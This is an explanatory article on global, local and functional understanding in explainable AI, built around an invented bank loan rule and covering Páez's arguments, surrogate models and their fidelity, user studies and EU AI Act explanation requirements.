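# Global, local and functional understanding of an AI system: how explanations produce each kind and how to test for it

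## What global, local and functional understanding are

Global, local and functional understanding are three ways a person can understand an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Someone with global understanding knows how the system turns inputs into outputs in general, including its exceptions and limits. Someone with local understanding knows why the system gave one particular output and what would have changed it. Functional understanding covers what the system is for and which inputs usually go with which outputs, but not how the system gets from one to the other.

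The terms come up mostly in explainable AI (XAI), the field of research that tries to make AI systems and their decisions comprehensible to people. XAI researchers have built many methods for generating explanations. Whether an explanation produces understanding, and which kind, is a separate question that is hard to answer because understanding can't be observed directly.

### Mental models

Psychologists and designers call the understanding in a person's head a mental model. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes mental models as internal representations that people build from experience and use to understand, explain and predict things, and to act. Its example is a computer novice who believes that the machine displays whatever she types and remembers it once she presses "save". Her model has no disks or memory chips in it, but she can still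 use it to predict correctly that switching off without saving will lose the work.

A wrong mental model can lead to harmful mistakes. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the outline of a research workshop, describes a programmer who believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software should skip. As a result, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

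Most mental models are somewhere between the two, roughly right but with gaps. Donald Norman, who studied human error with machines, found them incomplete, unstable and unscientific, with no firm boundaries; people value them more for being useful than for being accurate. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, cite his observations and contrast mental models, which users form quickly and without noticing, with conceptual models, which experts build slowly and deliberately. Anyone testing understanding needs to know what the person believes and have a correct account of the system to compare it with.

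*Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) notes that disciplines define mental models differently, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) equates a mental model, in the XAI context, with a user's understanding of the AI system. The two are worth distinguishing, because everyone who uses a system has some mental model of it, true or false, and that model counts as understanding only if it is right about the things that matter.

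*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) treats understanding as a latent construct. Researchers can't observe a person's mental model directly, so they have to infer understanding from what the person does. Reciting facts is weak evidence, because a person can memorize a definition without being able to use it. Better evidence comes from an unfamiliar situation where the person has to apply their knowledge flexibly.

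Asking people how well they understand a system does not solve the problem. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) studied 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked alongside a patrolling robot in a rehabilitation unit over five weeks. On topics where the staff lacked information about the robot, they grew more confident the longer they spent around it, but their answers to factual questions did not improve. In *How to Answer Why*, Schrills and Franke (2020) write that a key question for the field is how to survey mental models validly. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), researchers have typically used structured interviews, or probing questions about what people are thinking while they do another task.

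### The three kinds on a small loan rule

An invented bank rule is small enough to show all three kinds at once. The bank gives each applicant a score:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + years in job

Income is in units of 10,000. The bank approves a loan if the score is 6 or more, unless the applicant has three or more missed payments. Applicant A has an income of 4, one missed payment and no years in the job. The score is 8 − 3 + 0 = 5, so the bank declines the loan.

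A person with only functional understanding knows that the bank uses the rule to lend to people who are likely to repay. She also knows that high earners with clean records usually get their loans and that people with missed payments often do not, so A's refusal does not surprise her. But she cannot say whether A fell short by one point or by ten, or what would have changed the decision. Asked for a reason, she will probably blame the missed payment. For A she happens to be right, since without it A would have scored 8. The same guess is wrong for an applicant with an income of 2, one missed payment and no years in the job, who scores 1 and would score only 4 with a clean record. Missed payments are associated with refusals across the bank's applicants, but that pattern does not show what decided any one case.

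A person with only local understanding knows that A ended one point short and that any one of three changes would have been enough for approval: a year in the job, an income of 4.5, or no missed payment. She knows much less about the rule as a whole, and some of what she infers about it will be false. She may well conclude that a high enough income always gets an application approved. But the bank declines an applicant with an income of 10, three missed payments and no years in the job, even though that applicant scores 11. She could not have learned this from A's case, because the exception for three missed payments played no part in it.

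Global understanding of the rule means knowing the three weights, the cut-off at 6 and the exception. Given A's figures, a person who knows these can work out that A would be refused and every change that would have reversed the decision, and can do the same for any other applicant. For a rule this small, a person with global understanding can gain local understanding by doing the calculation.

Global understanding does not bring all of functional understanding. Suppose someone gets the same rule with the labels removed: twice the first number, minus three times the second, plus the third, with a cut-off and an exception. She can compute every output correctly but has no idea that the rule is about lending, so she can't say what it is for or whether it does its job well. Functional understanding involves knowing less about how the system works than global understanding does, but it can involve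 knowing more about the system's purpose.

The boundary between local and global understanding is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. If the bank tells A that her income contributed 8 points, she can divide by 4 to recover the weight on income. She has then learned something about the rule from her own case, although she has to assume that the weight is the same for everyone. That assumption holds here, but in a complex model the effect of income may depend on all the other inputs, in which case her inference would be wrong.

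### Where the distinction comes from

In 2019 the philosopher Páez compared the three kinds of understanding in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. XAI researchers already distinguished making a whole model transparent from explaining a single decision after the fact, and Páez asked whether these two aims lead to two different types of understanding. Philosophers call the candidates objectual understanding, which is the grasp of an object or system whose parts depend on one another, and understanding-why, which is the grasp of why something is the case.

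Páez illustrates understanding-why with global warming. He imagines a man who has heard many times on television that greenhouse gases cause most of it, and who knows nothing else about it. Páez says this man knows why the earth is warming but does not understand why, because he cannot answer questions about what would happen under different conditions, such as how a volcanic eruption on the scale of Krakatoa would affect temperatures. To answer them, he would need some grasp of how the atmosphere works, which is objectual understanding of a larger system. Following the philosopher Stephen Grimm, Páez concludes that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a local scale. On this view, global and local understanding of an AI model are the same kind of understanding and differ only in how much of the model they cover.

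Many philosophers hold that understanding why something happened requires a true explanation, while understanding a whole system can tolerate some falsehood. If I believe that vandals burned down my house when faulty wiring did it, I do not understand why it burned down. Páez answers this objection with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. The theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. The example seems to show that a simplification can support understanding, though not that an explanation naming the wrong cause can. Páez needs only the claim about simplification, because he thinks a fully true causal account of an opaque model's decision is unattainable. He compares the simpler models that researchers build to imitate opaque ones to a subway map, which distorts distances but must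 still get the lines and stations right.

The concept of functional understanding comes from psychology. Páez took it from *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, in which Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld contrast two ways of understanding why an alarm clock beeps. Mechanistic understanding concerns parts, processes and immediate causes, so it explains that the clock beeps because a circuit has closed between the buzzer and a power source. Functional understanding concerns functions, goals and purposes, so it explains that the clock beeps to wake its owner.

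Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld collect evidence that people think in these two ways. In an experiment by Lombrozo and Gwynne, participants read about a plant called a narp, whose speckled pattern comes from a gene and attracts butterflies that help with pollination. When asked why narps are speckled, participants could cite the gene, the butterflies or both. Those who mentioned the pattern's function were more likely to expect the narp's other properties in a new plant that also attracted butterflies. For living things, they were also less likely than other participants to expect those properties in a plant that shared only the gene. Other studies have found that people overestimate how well they understand the workings of devices such as flush toilets and helicopters. One suggested reason is that they mistake a functional understanding of the device for a mechanistic one. Asking people whether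 they understand something may therefore be a poor way to measure their understanding.

Páez changed the idea when he applied it to AI. For him, functional understanding of an opaque model's decision concerns the model's purpose and the relation between its features (the items of input it uses, such as income) and its decisions. The original definition includes purpose but does not explicitly mention the relation between inputs and decisions. The addition is understandable, because knowing a clock's purpose tells you what its buttons will do. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who points out that once he has recognised an object as an alarm clock, he can press a few buttons and expect a noise some hours later, without thinking about the electronics.

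A person who knows that the bank wants its money back knows what the loan rule ought to do, but she can learn what it does only from a record of decisions or from someone who has seen one. A customer who has read the bank's leaflet may know only the rule's purpose, while a data clerk who has noticed a pattern in columns of unlabelled numbers may know only its behaviour. The definition of functional understanding used here includes both.

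Páez and his source also differ over how deep the distinction goes. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld firmly defend only the weak thesis, that mechanistic and functional understanding are understanding of different things. They grant that the two differ in content, in what they are useful for and probably in how they feel, but argue that none of these differences makes them different kinds of understanding. Knowledge of statistics and knowledge of geometry also support different sorts of inference, yet people don't usually consider them two kinds of knowledge. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld offer only tentative arguments for the stronger thesis, that the two are different kinds of understanding. One is that functional understanding brings a standard with it, since anyone who knows what an alarm clock is for can judge whether it has done its job. Páez lists the same three differences and concludes that functional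 understanding seems to be "a different kind of understanding altogether", which is more than his source supports. The weak thesis is enough for testing people, because if mechanistic and functional understanding concern different facts, an examiner can test each by asking about different facts.

Páez thinks XAI should not settle for functional understanding, but Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) allow that it may be sufficient for most users in many cases. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of 27 open problems in the field, they repeat the threefold division but narrow functional understanding to correlations between inputs and outputs. They leave out purpose, even though they cite Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, who treat it as central. The manifesto is not independent support for the division, because Páez co-wrote it.

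### Rival classifications, and the trouble with "functional"

Other researchers divide understanding differently, sometimes using the same terms. Kulesza and colleagues, who studied how to explain a music recommender to its users, distinguish functional from structural mental models. People with a structural model know in detail how and why the system works, which is close to global understanding. People with a functional model know how to use the system but not how it works in detail. Páez uses "functional" in a different sense. An applicant who can fill in the bank's form and find the verdict has a functional model in Kulesza's sense, but may not know which applicants tend to get loans.

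Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish comprehension (knowing that) from enabledness (knowing how), each of which ranges from shallow to deep. A native English speaker who uses the present progressive ("she is reading") without error but can't say when it is correct has deep enabledness and shallow comprehension. A foreign learner may know the rule but fail to produce the form in conversation. Buschmeier and colleagues also apply the distinction to a scenario in which a bank's website rejects a client's loan application, and the client then asks it how the outcome would have differed with another income, loan amount or term. The client learns that the inputs depend on one another, and that small changes to several of them may work better than one large change. With more experimenting, the client becomes able to predict decisions.

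In the terms used here, this client starts with a local question and gains some global understanding. Comprehension (knowing that) and enabledness (knowing how) can each concern one decision or the whole rule, so neither corresponds to local or global understanding. Buschmeier and colleagues add that comprehension and enabledness are hard to separate in practice, because comprehension can be observed only through what a person is able to do.

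Others have matched up the vocabularies anyway. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, treat Kulesza's functional understanding and Buschmeier's enabledness as similar, and measure functional understanding by how well people predict a model's outputs. Prediction is reasonable to measure, but it is not specific to functional understanding as Páez defines it. For example, someone who knows the full loan formula will predict the bank's decisions better than someone who knows only the usual pattern.

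Gero and colleagues use the terms closest to "global" and "local". They studied an AI agent that gives one-word hints in a guessing game, and divided knowledge of the agent into global knowledge, local knowledge and knowledge distribution. Global knowledge covers how the agent behaves over whole games, such as the fact that it does not remember earlier rounds. Local knowledge covers how it behaves at the level of a single hint, such as the fact that 11 per cent of its hints are antonyms. Knowledge distribution covers which topics the agent is good at. About 35 per cent of its hints on geography were bad, compared with 11 per cent on food.

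Readers moving between the literatures can easily misread that last item. A statement about how often the agent gives antonyms describes a pattern over many outputs. It doesn't explain why the agent gave a particular hint for a particular word, so this report counts it as functional understanding. Páez's scheme has no separate category for knowledge distribution. It fits best under the limits that global understanding is supposed to include, and it may be the most useful part for a system that answers questions on every subject. Gero and colleagues also show why a diagram of how a system is built does not amount to global understanding. Their agent had access to a database with many facts about Paris, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

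Usage of these terms varies, and "functional" varies the most. It can refer to the purpose of a system, to the pattern linking its inputs and outputs, to both together, or to the ability to use the system. XAI researchers also speak of functional metrics of explanations, which score a property of the explanation itself, such as fidelity (how closely it matches what the model actually does). These metrics don't involve people, so a good score is not evidence of functional understanding, or of any other kind. Longo and colleagues complain that current evaluations typically examine the methods and leave out the user. They cite a survey of 127 works on counterfactual explainers (methods that state what change to an input would have changed the output), of which only 36 included an evaluation with people.

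### Explanations are one thing, understanding another

"Global" and "local" can also describe either an explanation or the understanding a person has after seeing it. Most XAI papers use them for explanations. A global explanation is about the whole model. It may be the model's own rules, if they are simple enough to print, or a surrogate, which is a simpler model built to imitate the original. A local explanation is about one output, for instance a list of the features that counted most in A's refusal.

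The kind of explanation a person receives does not determine the kind of understanding they gain. Longo and colleagues say only that, at first sight, global explanations appear to produce global understanding and local explanations local understanding. If A is given the complete loan rule, she may check her own figures, see that she was one point short, and forget the rest. The global explanation has then given her only local understanding. A loan officer who reads a hundred local explanations may gradually work out the weights but still not know about the exception if nobody with three missed payments has applied. Buschmeier and colleagues point out that an explanation can also leave a person with no understanding, or with a false impression of having some.

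Páez doubts that some popular local explanations produce local understanding. One example is LIME, which makes small changes to an input, measures how the output changes, and lists the features that mattered most. LIME ignores the computation between input and output, so he classes the understanding it offers as functional. In his view, people who tinker with inputs this way reach only weakly supported generalisations, and real counterfactual reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works.

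The disagreement is about how much a person must know about one decision to count as understanding it. Suppose A learns from a tool, which has tested the change, that one year in the job would have got her the loan. By the definition used here, she has half of local understanding, because she knows something that would have changed the decision but not why it would have. She therefore can't work out whether a year in the job would still have been enough if she had missed a second payment. Someone who knows how the score works can answer that it would not, since 8 − 6 + 1 is only 3, but A has to go back to the tool.

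## Choosing which kind of understanding to aim for

How much A needs to know about her refusal depends on what she plans to do about it. Other people who deal with the bank's rule need different things. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), divides the people who receive explanations into four groups: data scientists, system operators, people affected by the system's decisions, and regulators, judges and auditors. The time a person has, her technical expertise and the stakes also affect whether she needs an explanation of a single decision and how simple it should be.

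### Matching the kind to the job

A clerk in the bank's branch who tells customers whether it is worth applying for a loan needs only functional understanding, even though she uses the rule every day. She has to know that the bank wants its money back and which applicants usually get a loan. Her guesses will sometimes be wrong, but the actual decision soon corrects them, and the customer loses little except time.

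Applicant A wants to contest her refusal, so she needs local understanding. Suppose the bank has recorded a missed payment that she made on time. The error is worth disputing because it cost her the loan. The applicant with an income of 2 and one missed payment would gain nothing from the same dispute, since the bank would refuse her even with a clean record. Both need to know how far they fell short and how much the missed payment counted, but not that there is an exception for three missed payments. Someone who thinks the bank should not have that exception is contesting the rule, so she needs some global understanding.

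An auditor needs global understanding because she has to find faults that nobody has complained about yet. She can learn little from past decisions about a rule that no past applicant has triggered. She also needs the part of functional understanding that concerns purpose. She can't judge whether three missed payments is a sensible cutoff unless she knows that the bank is trying to predict who will repay.

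Deciding when to overrule the system takes both local and global understanding. Suppose a loan officer is reviewing the applicant with an income of 10 and three missed payments, whom the bank declined despite a score of 11. She needs local understanding to see that the exception decided the case and that the score was fine. She also needs to know that the rule counts missed payments without considering when or why they happened. If all three fell in the months the applicant spent in hospital, she has a good reason to overrule the decision. Knowing such limits is part of global understanding, and it may help her more than remembering the weights.

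People rarely want an explanation for its own sake. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, argues that what they ultimately want depends more on the setting than on the individual. He cites a conference that asked its attendees to choose between a human surgeon with a 15 per cent risk of death and a robot with a 2 per cent risk that worked in a way nobody knew. All but one chose the human. Boge takes the ultimate aim in medical practice to be getting patients to accept the most reliable method, or simply saving lives. These aims are worthy, but acceptance is a bad standard for choosing an explanation, because a soothing story about the robot might persuade patients as well as a true one. It is safer to choose an explanation based on what the person must be able to do after receiving it.

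### Páez's argument, step by step

Páez thinks that functional understanding is too little for most of what XAI is supposed to achieve. His argument has four steps:

1. To understand a decision, a person must be able to answer what-if questions about it.
2. To answer them, she needs some grasp of how the model works.
3. Understanding a decision is therefore a localised form of understanding the model.
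4. Functional understanding does without that grasp, so it is a different and more limited kind.

It is reasonable to require people to answer what-if questions, but most people will be able to answer some and not others. Whoever sets the standard has to decide how many answers must be right and which questions matter for the job. Correct answers can also come from memory. If a friend at the bank gives A a list of ten changes and their results, she can answer those ten questions and still be unable to answer an eleventh.

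The claim that answering what-if questions requires a grasp of the model is more doubtful. It is convincing for Páez's own example, global warming, because nobody can rerun the earth's climate without people in it. But anyone with access to an AI model can change an input and run it again.

How much a person can learn from such tinkering, which Páez distrusts, depends on the size of the model. Suppose the loan rule accepts only whole numbers, with incomes from 0 to 10, up to five missed payments and up to 20 years in the job. That makes 11 × 6 × 21 = 1,386 possible applicants, and a patient person could try them all and record the results in a table. She could then correctly answer every what-if question about the bank's decisions, even if she never worked out the formula. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are more than a billion combinations. She could try only a small fraction and would have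 to guess the rest, and knowing something about how the model works would help her judge which guesses to trust. So Páez is right about large models in practice, but a person can in principle answer what-if questions without knowing how a model works.

Exact answers about the model can still mislead people about their own lives. An applicant with an income of 3.5, one missed payment and one year in her job scores 7 − 3 + 1 = 5, and a tool correctly reports that an income of 4 would have been enough. She moves to an employer who pays 4, but her years in the job drop to zero, so her score is still 5. In the later book chapter *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez criticises counterfactual tools for changing one input while holding the others fixed. The loan formula doesn't include the connection between income and years in the job either. The applicant has to know what "years in job" means and what happens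 to it when she resigns.

If the first two steps hold, understanding a decision requires some understanding of the model, though it may be very little. A needs to know the weights and the cut-off that applied to her, but she does not need to know about the exception. Páez makes the stronger claim that understanding a model's individual decisions requires simplified stand-ins for the model. His premises do not support this if the stand-in has to cover the whole model, because an accurate account of the part that handled A's case would be enough. Someone who has to give people local understanding therefore does not need to teach them the entire model first.

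### Three complaints about functional understanding

Páez also has three practical complaints. One concerns distribution shift, a change in the kind of inputs a system receives, after which past patterns may no longer hold. He argues that without at least a local understanding of how a model works, nobody can be confident that it has picked up lasting patterns.

Suppose the government lets borrowers skip payments during a recession, and credit agencies record each skipped payment as missed. Many reliable borrowers now have three missed payments on record. Someone who knows the loan rule can foresee that the bank will refuse them, while someone who knows only the usual pattern will find out after many have been refused. The complaint is justified here, although foreseeing the refusals also requires knowing about the government's scheme.

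Boge cites an argument by Durán and Formanek that extensive testing can justify relying on a model's outputs even if nobody can see inside it, but he adds that testing is sometimes not enough. In lending, for example, the bank can check whether the people it lent to are repaying, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and those are the people the recession has affected.

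A second complaint is that methods designed for functional understanding are more likely to cater to users' preferences and expectations, and so to oversimplify. This is the weakest of the three complaints. Páez cites no experiment that compares the methods on this point, and he admits that the simplified models he prefers can also give false assurance. A leaflet promising loans to "good earners with clean records" and a summary of the formula that omits the exception both oversimplify the rule.

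The remaining complaint, made by Páez, is that nobody can settle who is to blame for an unexpected and harmful decision if all anyone knows about the model is its past accuracy. Boge discusses a hypothetical case from Baum and colleagues in which a fully automated hiring system ranks an applicant last, largely because she is a Black woman. If an explanation had shown this to a member of staff, he would have been in a position to bear responsibility for rejecting her. The system's accuracy record would not have shown him why she was ranked last.

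Functional understanding can include more than an accuracy record. An investigator could resubmit April's application with only her race and sex changed. If April then rose from last place to near the top, the investigator would have strong evidence of discrimination without knowing how the system computes its rankings. Páez classes methods that change inputs as functional, so his complaint is less damaging to functional understanding than it looks. Even a complete account of the model cannot show who bought the system or who ignored a warning about it.

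### When functional understanding is enough

In a footnote, Páez himself makes an exception for the systems that recommend books on Amazon and films on Netflix. Their owners and users may be satisfied with the rule "If you liked x, you might like y", because looking for the mechanism is not worth the effort. He does not extend the exception to developers.

The film case is easy because a bad recommendation wastes an evening at most, and the viewer notices it without help. The branch clerk is in much the same position. For a refused applicant, though, the loan may matter a great deal, and she can't tell from a bare refusal whether it was a mistake.

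Longo and colleagues go further than the footnote by accepting functional understanding for most users, but they state this view in one sentence and give no examples. The view is plausible if most everyday uses of AI resemble choosing a film, but it doesn't justify settling for functional understanding in lending, hiring or medicine.

Páez gives a stronger reply in his later chapter, where he treats understanding as success in using what one knows. He draws on the philosophers Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, for whom understanding something means being able to draw correct what-if inferences about it. He adds that fixing a system, improving it, profiting from it and even gaming it can all be signs of understanding. No single benchmark applies everywhere, and the way to judge a person's understanding is to look at her performance rather than speculate about what is in her head.

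On this view, the branch clerk, who steers customers correctly, arguably understands the rule well enough for her job. Páez does not draw that conclusion. He still prefers simplified models of the whole system to counterfactual explanations of single decisions, which he thinks show people how to change an output but not why it changes. An experiment he cites, by van der Waa and colleagues, only partly supports this preference. Compared with participants who saw no explanation, those who saw only counterfactuals were no better at naming the factor that decided a piece of advice or at predicting the system's advice in new situations. Those who saw rules were better at naming the factor but not at predicting. If understanding is success in use, the rules improved understanding only for naming the factor.

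### Whether a simplified account can be good enough

A simple explanation of a complex model has to leave things out, so it will be partly false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, argues that explanations of opaque models must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. Philosophers disagree about whether people can gain understanding from partly false explanations. Longo and colleagues describe a range of positions, from the traditional view that explanations must be true to the opposite view that even distorted or false accounts can provide understanding. A common middle position is that only the central claims have to be true.

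The philosopher Catherine Elgin takes the permissive view. She calls the models and idealisations that scientists rely on "felicitous falsehoods". In a passage that Páez quotes, she explains that a model can be "true enough" if it is approximately true, departs from the truth in ways that don't matter, or is false only in cases that nobody cares about. Whether a model is true enough can depend on the purpose it is used for.

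The ideal gas law is a standard example. It assumes that gas molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but a student who learns the law better understands why a tyre's pressure rises on a hot day. Leaving out the forces between molecules causes little error at ordinary pressures and makes it easier to see how pressure depends on temperature. Defenders of XAI methods argue that a simple stand-in for an opaque model can help people in the same way. Critics call such explanations rationalisations, plausible stories that may have little to do with the model's computation and that leave people with a false sense of understanding.

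The comparison with physics answers part of this criticism. An explanation can work differently from the model and still be useful, just as the gas law is. But physicists have checked the gas law against real gases and know roughly when it stops being accurate. The same confidence in an XAI method is justified only after someone has checked its explanations against the model.

The loan rule shows that the same inaccuracy can be harmless for one person and serious for another. Suppose the bank explains the formula and the cut-off but leaves out the exception. For every applicant with fewer than three missed payments, this shorter rule gives the right decision, the right margin and the right list of changes that would have reversed the decision, as long as those changes keep her below three missed payments. The rule is therefore accurate enough for A. But an auditor who relied on it would be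 wrong about applicants with three or more missed payments, the group the bank treats most harshly.

Other false accounts help no one. Suppose the bank tells A that it refused her because she rents her home. If most refused applicants rent, this account will predict the bank's decisions fairly well, but the rule doesn't include housing, so buying a flat would change nothing. Besides matching the outputs, a simplified account must therefore give the right answers to the what-if questions the person will act on, and she must know where it stops being reliable. Páez asks that simplified models be "absolutely transparent about their limitations". The bank could do this here by adding that the shorter rule applies only to applicants with fewer than three missed payments.

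### When global explanations helped and when they added work

Explanations take effort to use, so more explanation is not always better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) tries to explain why user studies contradict one another about global explanations, including lists of how much weight a model gives each variable and model cards, which describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use. Some studies found that these explanations helped people understand the model and avoid trusting it too much, while others found that they added to the workload without improving performance.

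Ziadeh and Knoche think the task determines whether global explanations help. The explanations helped when people judged a prediction made from a table of data, such as the risk that an offender would commit another crime. The link between the data and the prediction was hard to see, so it was useful to know what each variable did. The explanations did not help when people could read the text themselves and check the system's answer against it.

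This idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from four studies, two in which global explanations helped and two in which they didn't. Ziadeh and Knoche's own coding lists one of the two unhelpful cases, by Ahn and colleagues, as using tabular data. They also cite a study by Wang and Yin as evidence that global explanations helped, after citing it earlier as evidence that such explanations had no effect. None of the four studies recruited the people who would use such a system, and only 12 of the 41 papers in the whole survey did.

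Ziadeh and Knoche also claim that experts in a field rely less on local explanations and more on global ones, because experts can judge a case from the raw data. The support for this claim is similarly limited, since they again cite Wang and Yin, whose participants were online crowd workers. A designer who builds for doctors or loan officers should test whether the claim holds for them.

Two other observations in the survey help with deciding when to overrule the system. People often skip explanations when a case looks clear-cut, and look for them when the evidence is uncertain or mixed, as it is for the applicant with a high income and three missed payments. Although people can often check text and images for themselves, Ziadeh and Knoche still recommend global explanations for such work, because tired users may look only at what the AI has highlighted. A radiologist can check a spot the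 system has circled by looking at it, but she also needs to know what kinds of tumour the system tends to miss, because those may not be circled.

### What EU law requires

In the European Union, the law settles part of the choice. The General Data Protection Regulation already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The AI Act adds rules on technical documentation and instructions for high-risk systems, which concern the system as a whole. Article 86 of the final *EU AI Act* also includes a specific requirement to explain individual outputs, which CERRE criticised the draft for lacking in 2023. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision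 has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's duties. According to the National Law Review, those for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page lists it as 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date has not moved. That suggests the right already applies, but it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those are not yet in force. Article 86 also requires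 less than local understanding as defined here, since it doesn't expressly require anyone to tell A what would have changed the decision.

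## Giving people global understanding

The bank's auditor needs to know the rule's weights, its cut-off and its exception. If the rule is simple enough to read, the bank can show it to her. If it is too complicated, someone can build a simpler model that approximates it for her to study. Failing that, she can look at explanations of many individual decisions and work out the general pattern herself. This is often the only option with an XAI tool.

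### Showing people a readable model

The loan rule fits on two lines, so the bank can print it, but the auditor also has to know what unit income is in and what the bank counts as a missed payment. Because she couldn't infer the exception from the formula, the bank should print the two together. A worked example of an ordinary applicant shows her the arithmetic, and a second example, with an income of 10 and three missed payments, shows her that the exception overrides the formula. Then she should work out a few cases on her own.

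A model's readability depends partly on its notation. As a formula, the loan rule has three weights, a cut-off and an exception. As a list of if-then rules for applicants with whole-number inputs, it needs 17 separate conditions for approval, such as "at most one missed payment, an income of at least 4 and at least one year in the job". A decision tree, which asks one question at a time and branches on the answer, would need at least 17 branches that end in approval. Few people would learn them all. The exception, however, is easy to state as a rule and impossible to express as a weight, because no fixed number of points per missed payment can take off 3 points for each of the first two and then rule out a loan at the third. The clearest version of this model is therefore a formula plus one rule.

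Even a small decision tree is hard to understand as a whole. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues trained trees with 6 to 10 end points to predict heart disease, and analysed the answers of 49 online participants. For some patients, participants saw only the path through the tree that led to the prediction. For others, they saw every rule that led to a high-risk verdict, plus a note of which one applied. Participants marked which features had mattered. For a simple tree, they got 7 per cent of the features wrong with the single path and 19 per cent with the full list. For a harder tree, they got 13 per cent wrong with the single path and 30 per cent with the full list.

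Participants' own ratings did not reflect this. When asked whether they understood "how the model would behave for another patient", they gave the highest ratings to the full list for the harder tree, though the differences between the versions were too small to be reliable. The error figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the correct answer for a full list included every feature in the tree, so there was more to get wrong. Wording also caused some of the errors. When the harder explanations used phrases such as "even if BMI is healthy", around half the participants or more left out the feature that came after "even if".

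A readable model is sometimes accurate enough to replace an opaque one. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez describes a checklist by Jung and colleagues for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only a defendant's age and record of missed court dates. On 165,000 cases, it did as well as a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) given 64 features.

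On some other datasets, simple models are less accurate than opaque ones. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) trained a simple weighted formula to predict house prices in an American county. It was off by $145,100 on average, against $132,500 for a random forest. On data about heart disease, the simple formula was right about 70 per cent of the time and the forest 85 per cent. The comparison takes little effort, so it is worth making before trying to imitate an opaque model.

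### Surrogates and fidelity

If the readable model is not accurate enough, the opaque one stays in use and people study a surrogate of it. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect a large set of inputs, including unusual ones.
2. Run the opaque model on them and record its outputs.
3. Train a simple model to reproduce those outputs. What really happened to the applicants plays no part here, since a good surrogate copies the model's mistakes too.
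4. Run both models on fresh inputs and count how often they agree.

The result of the last step is the surrogate's fidelity:

fidelity = inputs on which surrogate and model give the same output ÷ inputs tested

Suppose the bank keeps its rule secret, and a consultant produces a surrogate that has the right formula and cut-off but lacks the exception for three or more missed payments. Of the bank's last 1,000 applicants, 40 had three or more missed payments, and 25 of them scored 6 or more. The surrogate approves these 25, whom the bank declined. The two agree on everyone else, so the fidelity is 975 out of 1,000, or 97.5 per cent.

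The surrogate matches the bank on only 15 of the 40 applicants with three or more missed payments, or 37.5 per cent. Because it matches the bank on nearly all applicants overall, the overall figure would still reassure most readers of the consultant's report, and an auditor who studied the surrogate would have no reason to suspect that an exception was missing.

The choice of test inputs also changes the figure. Across all 1,386 possible applicants with whole-number values, the same surrogate agrees with the bank on 968, or about 70 per cent, because half of these hypothetical applicants have three or more missed payments. Both figures are correct, but the higher one describes recent applicants and would fall if a recession brought in more people with bad records.

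So the auditor should ask for the surrogate's fidelity on each group, especially the small ones. When the output is a number rather than a category, researchers usually measure the average gap between surrogate and model, which can also hide differences between groups. Bo and colleagues also trained a single formula to imitate their random forest. Its prices differed from the forest's by an average of $54,300 for houses under 2,500 square feet and $107,000 for larger ones. The overall average of $68,400 overstates the gap for the smaller houses and understates it for the larger ones.

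A surrogate with high fidelity in every group may still work differently from the model. Suppose people who have been in their jobs longer also tend to earn more. One surrogate might use income and missed payments, another might use years in the job and missed payments, and both might match the bank on nine applicants in ten. Someone who learned the first surrogate would tell A that another year in her job would make no difference, when it would get her the loan. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, in which many different models are equally accurate, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

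Páez says that this variety is possible because there is no known ground truth to check surrogates against. That is too pessimistic for the what-if questions, because rerunning the original model with the extra year would show which surrogate is right. Anyone who teaches from a surrogate should first run this check on the changes people are likely to ask about.

### What very simple surrogates can teach

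Páez is interested in surrogates that a layperson can follow, such as short rule lists, small trees and checklists. He calls them toy surrogate models, after the toy models that scientists use to begin to understand something complicated, such as the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. A toy surrogate is possible only if the model's features mean something to the user, as income does but the brightness of a single pixel does not.

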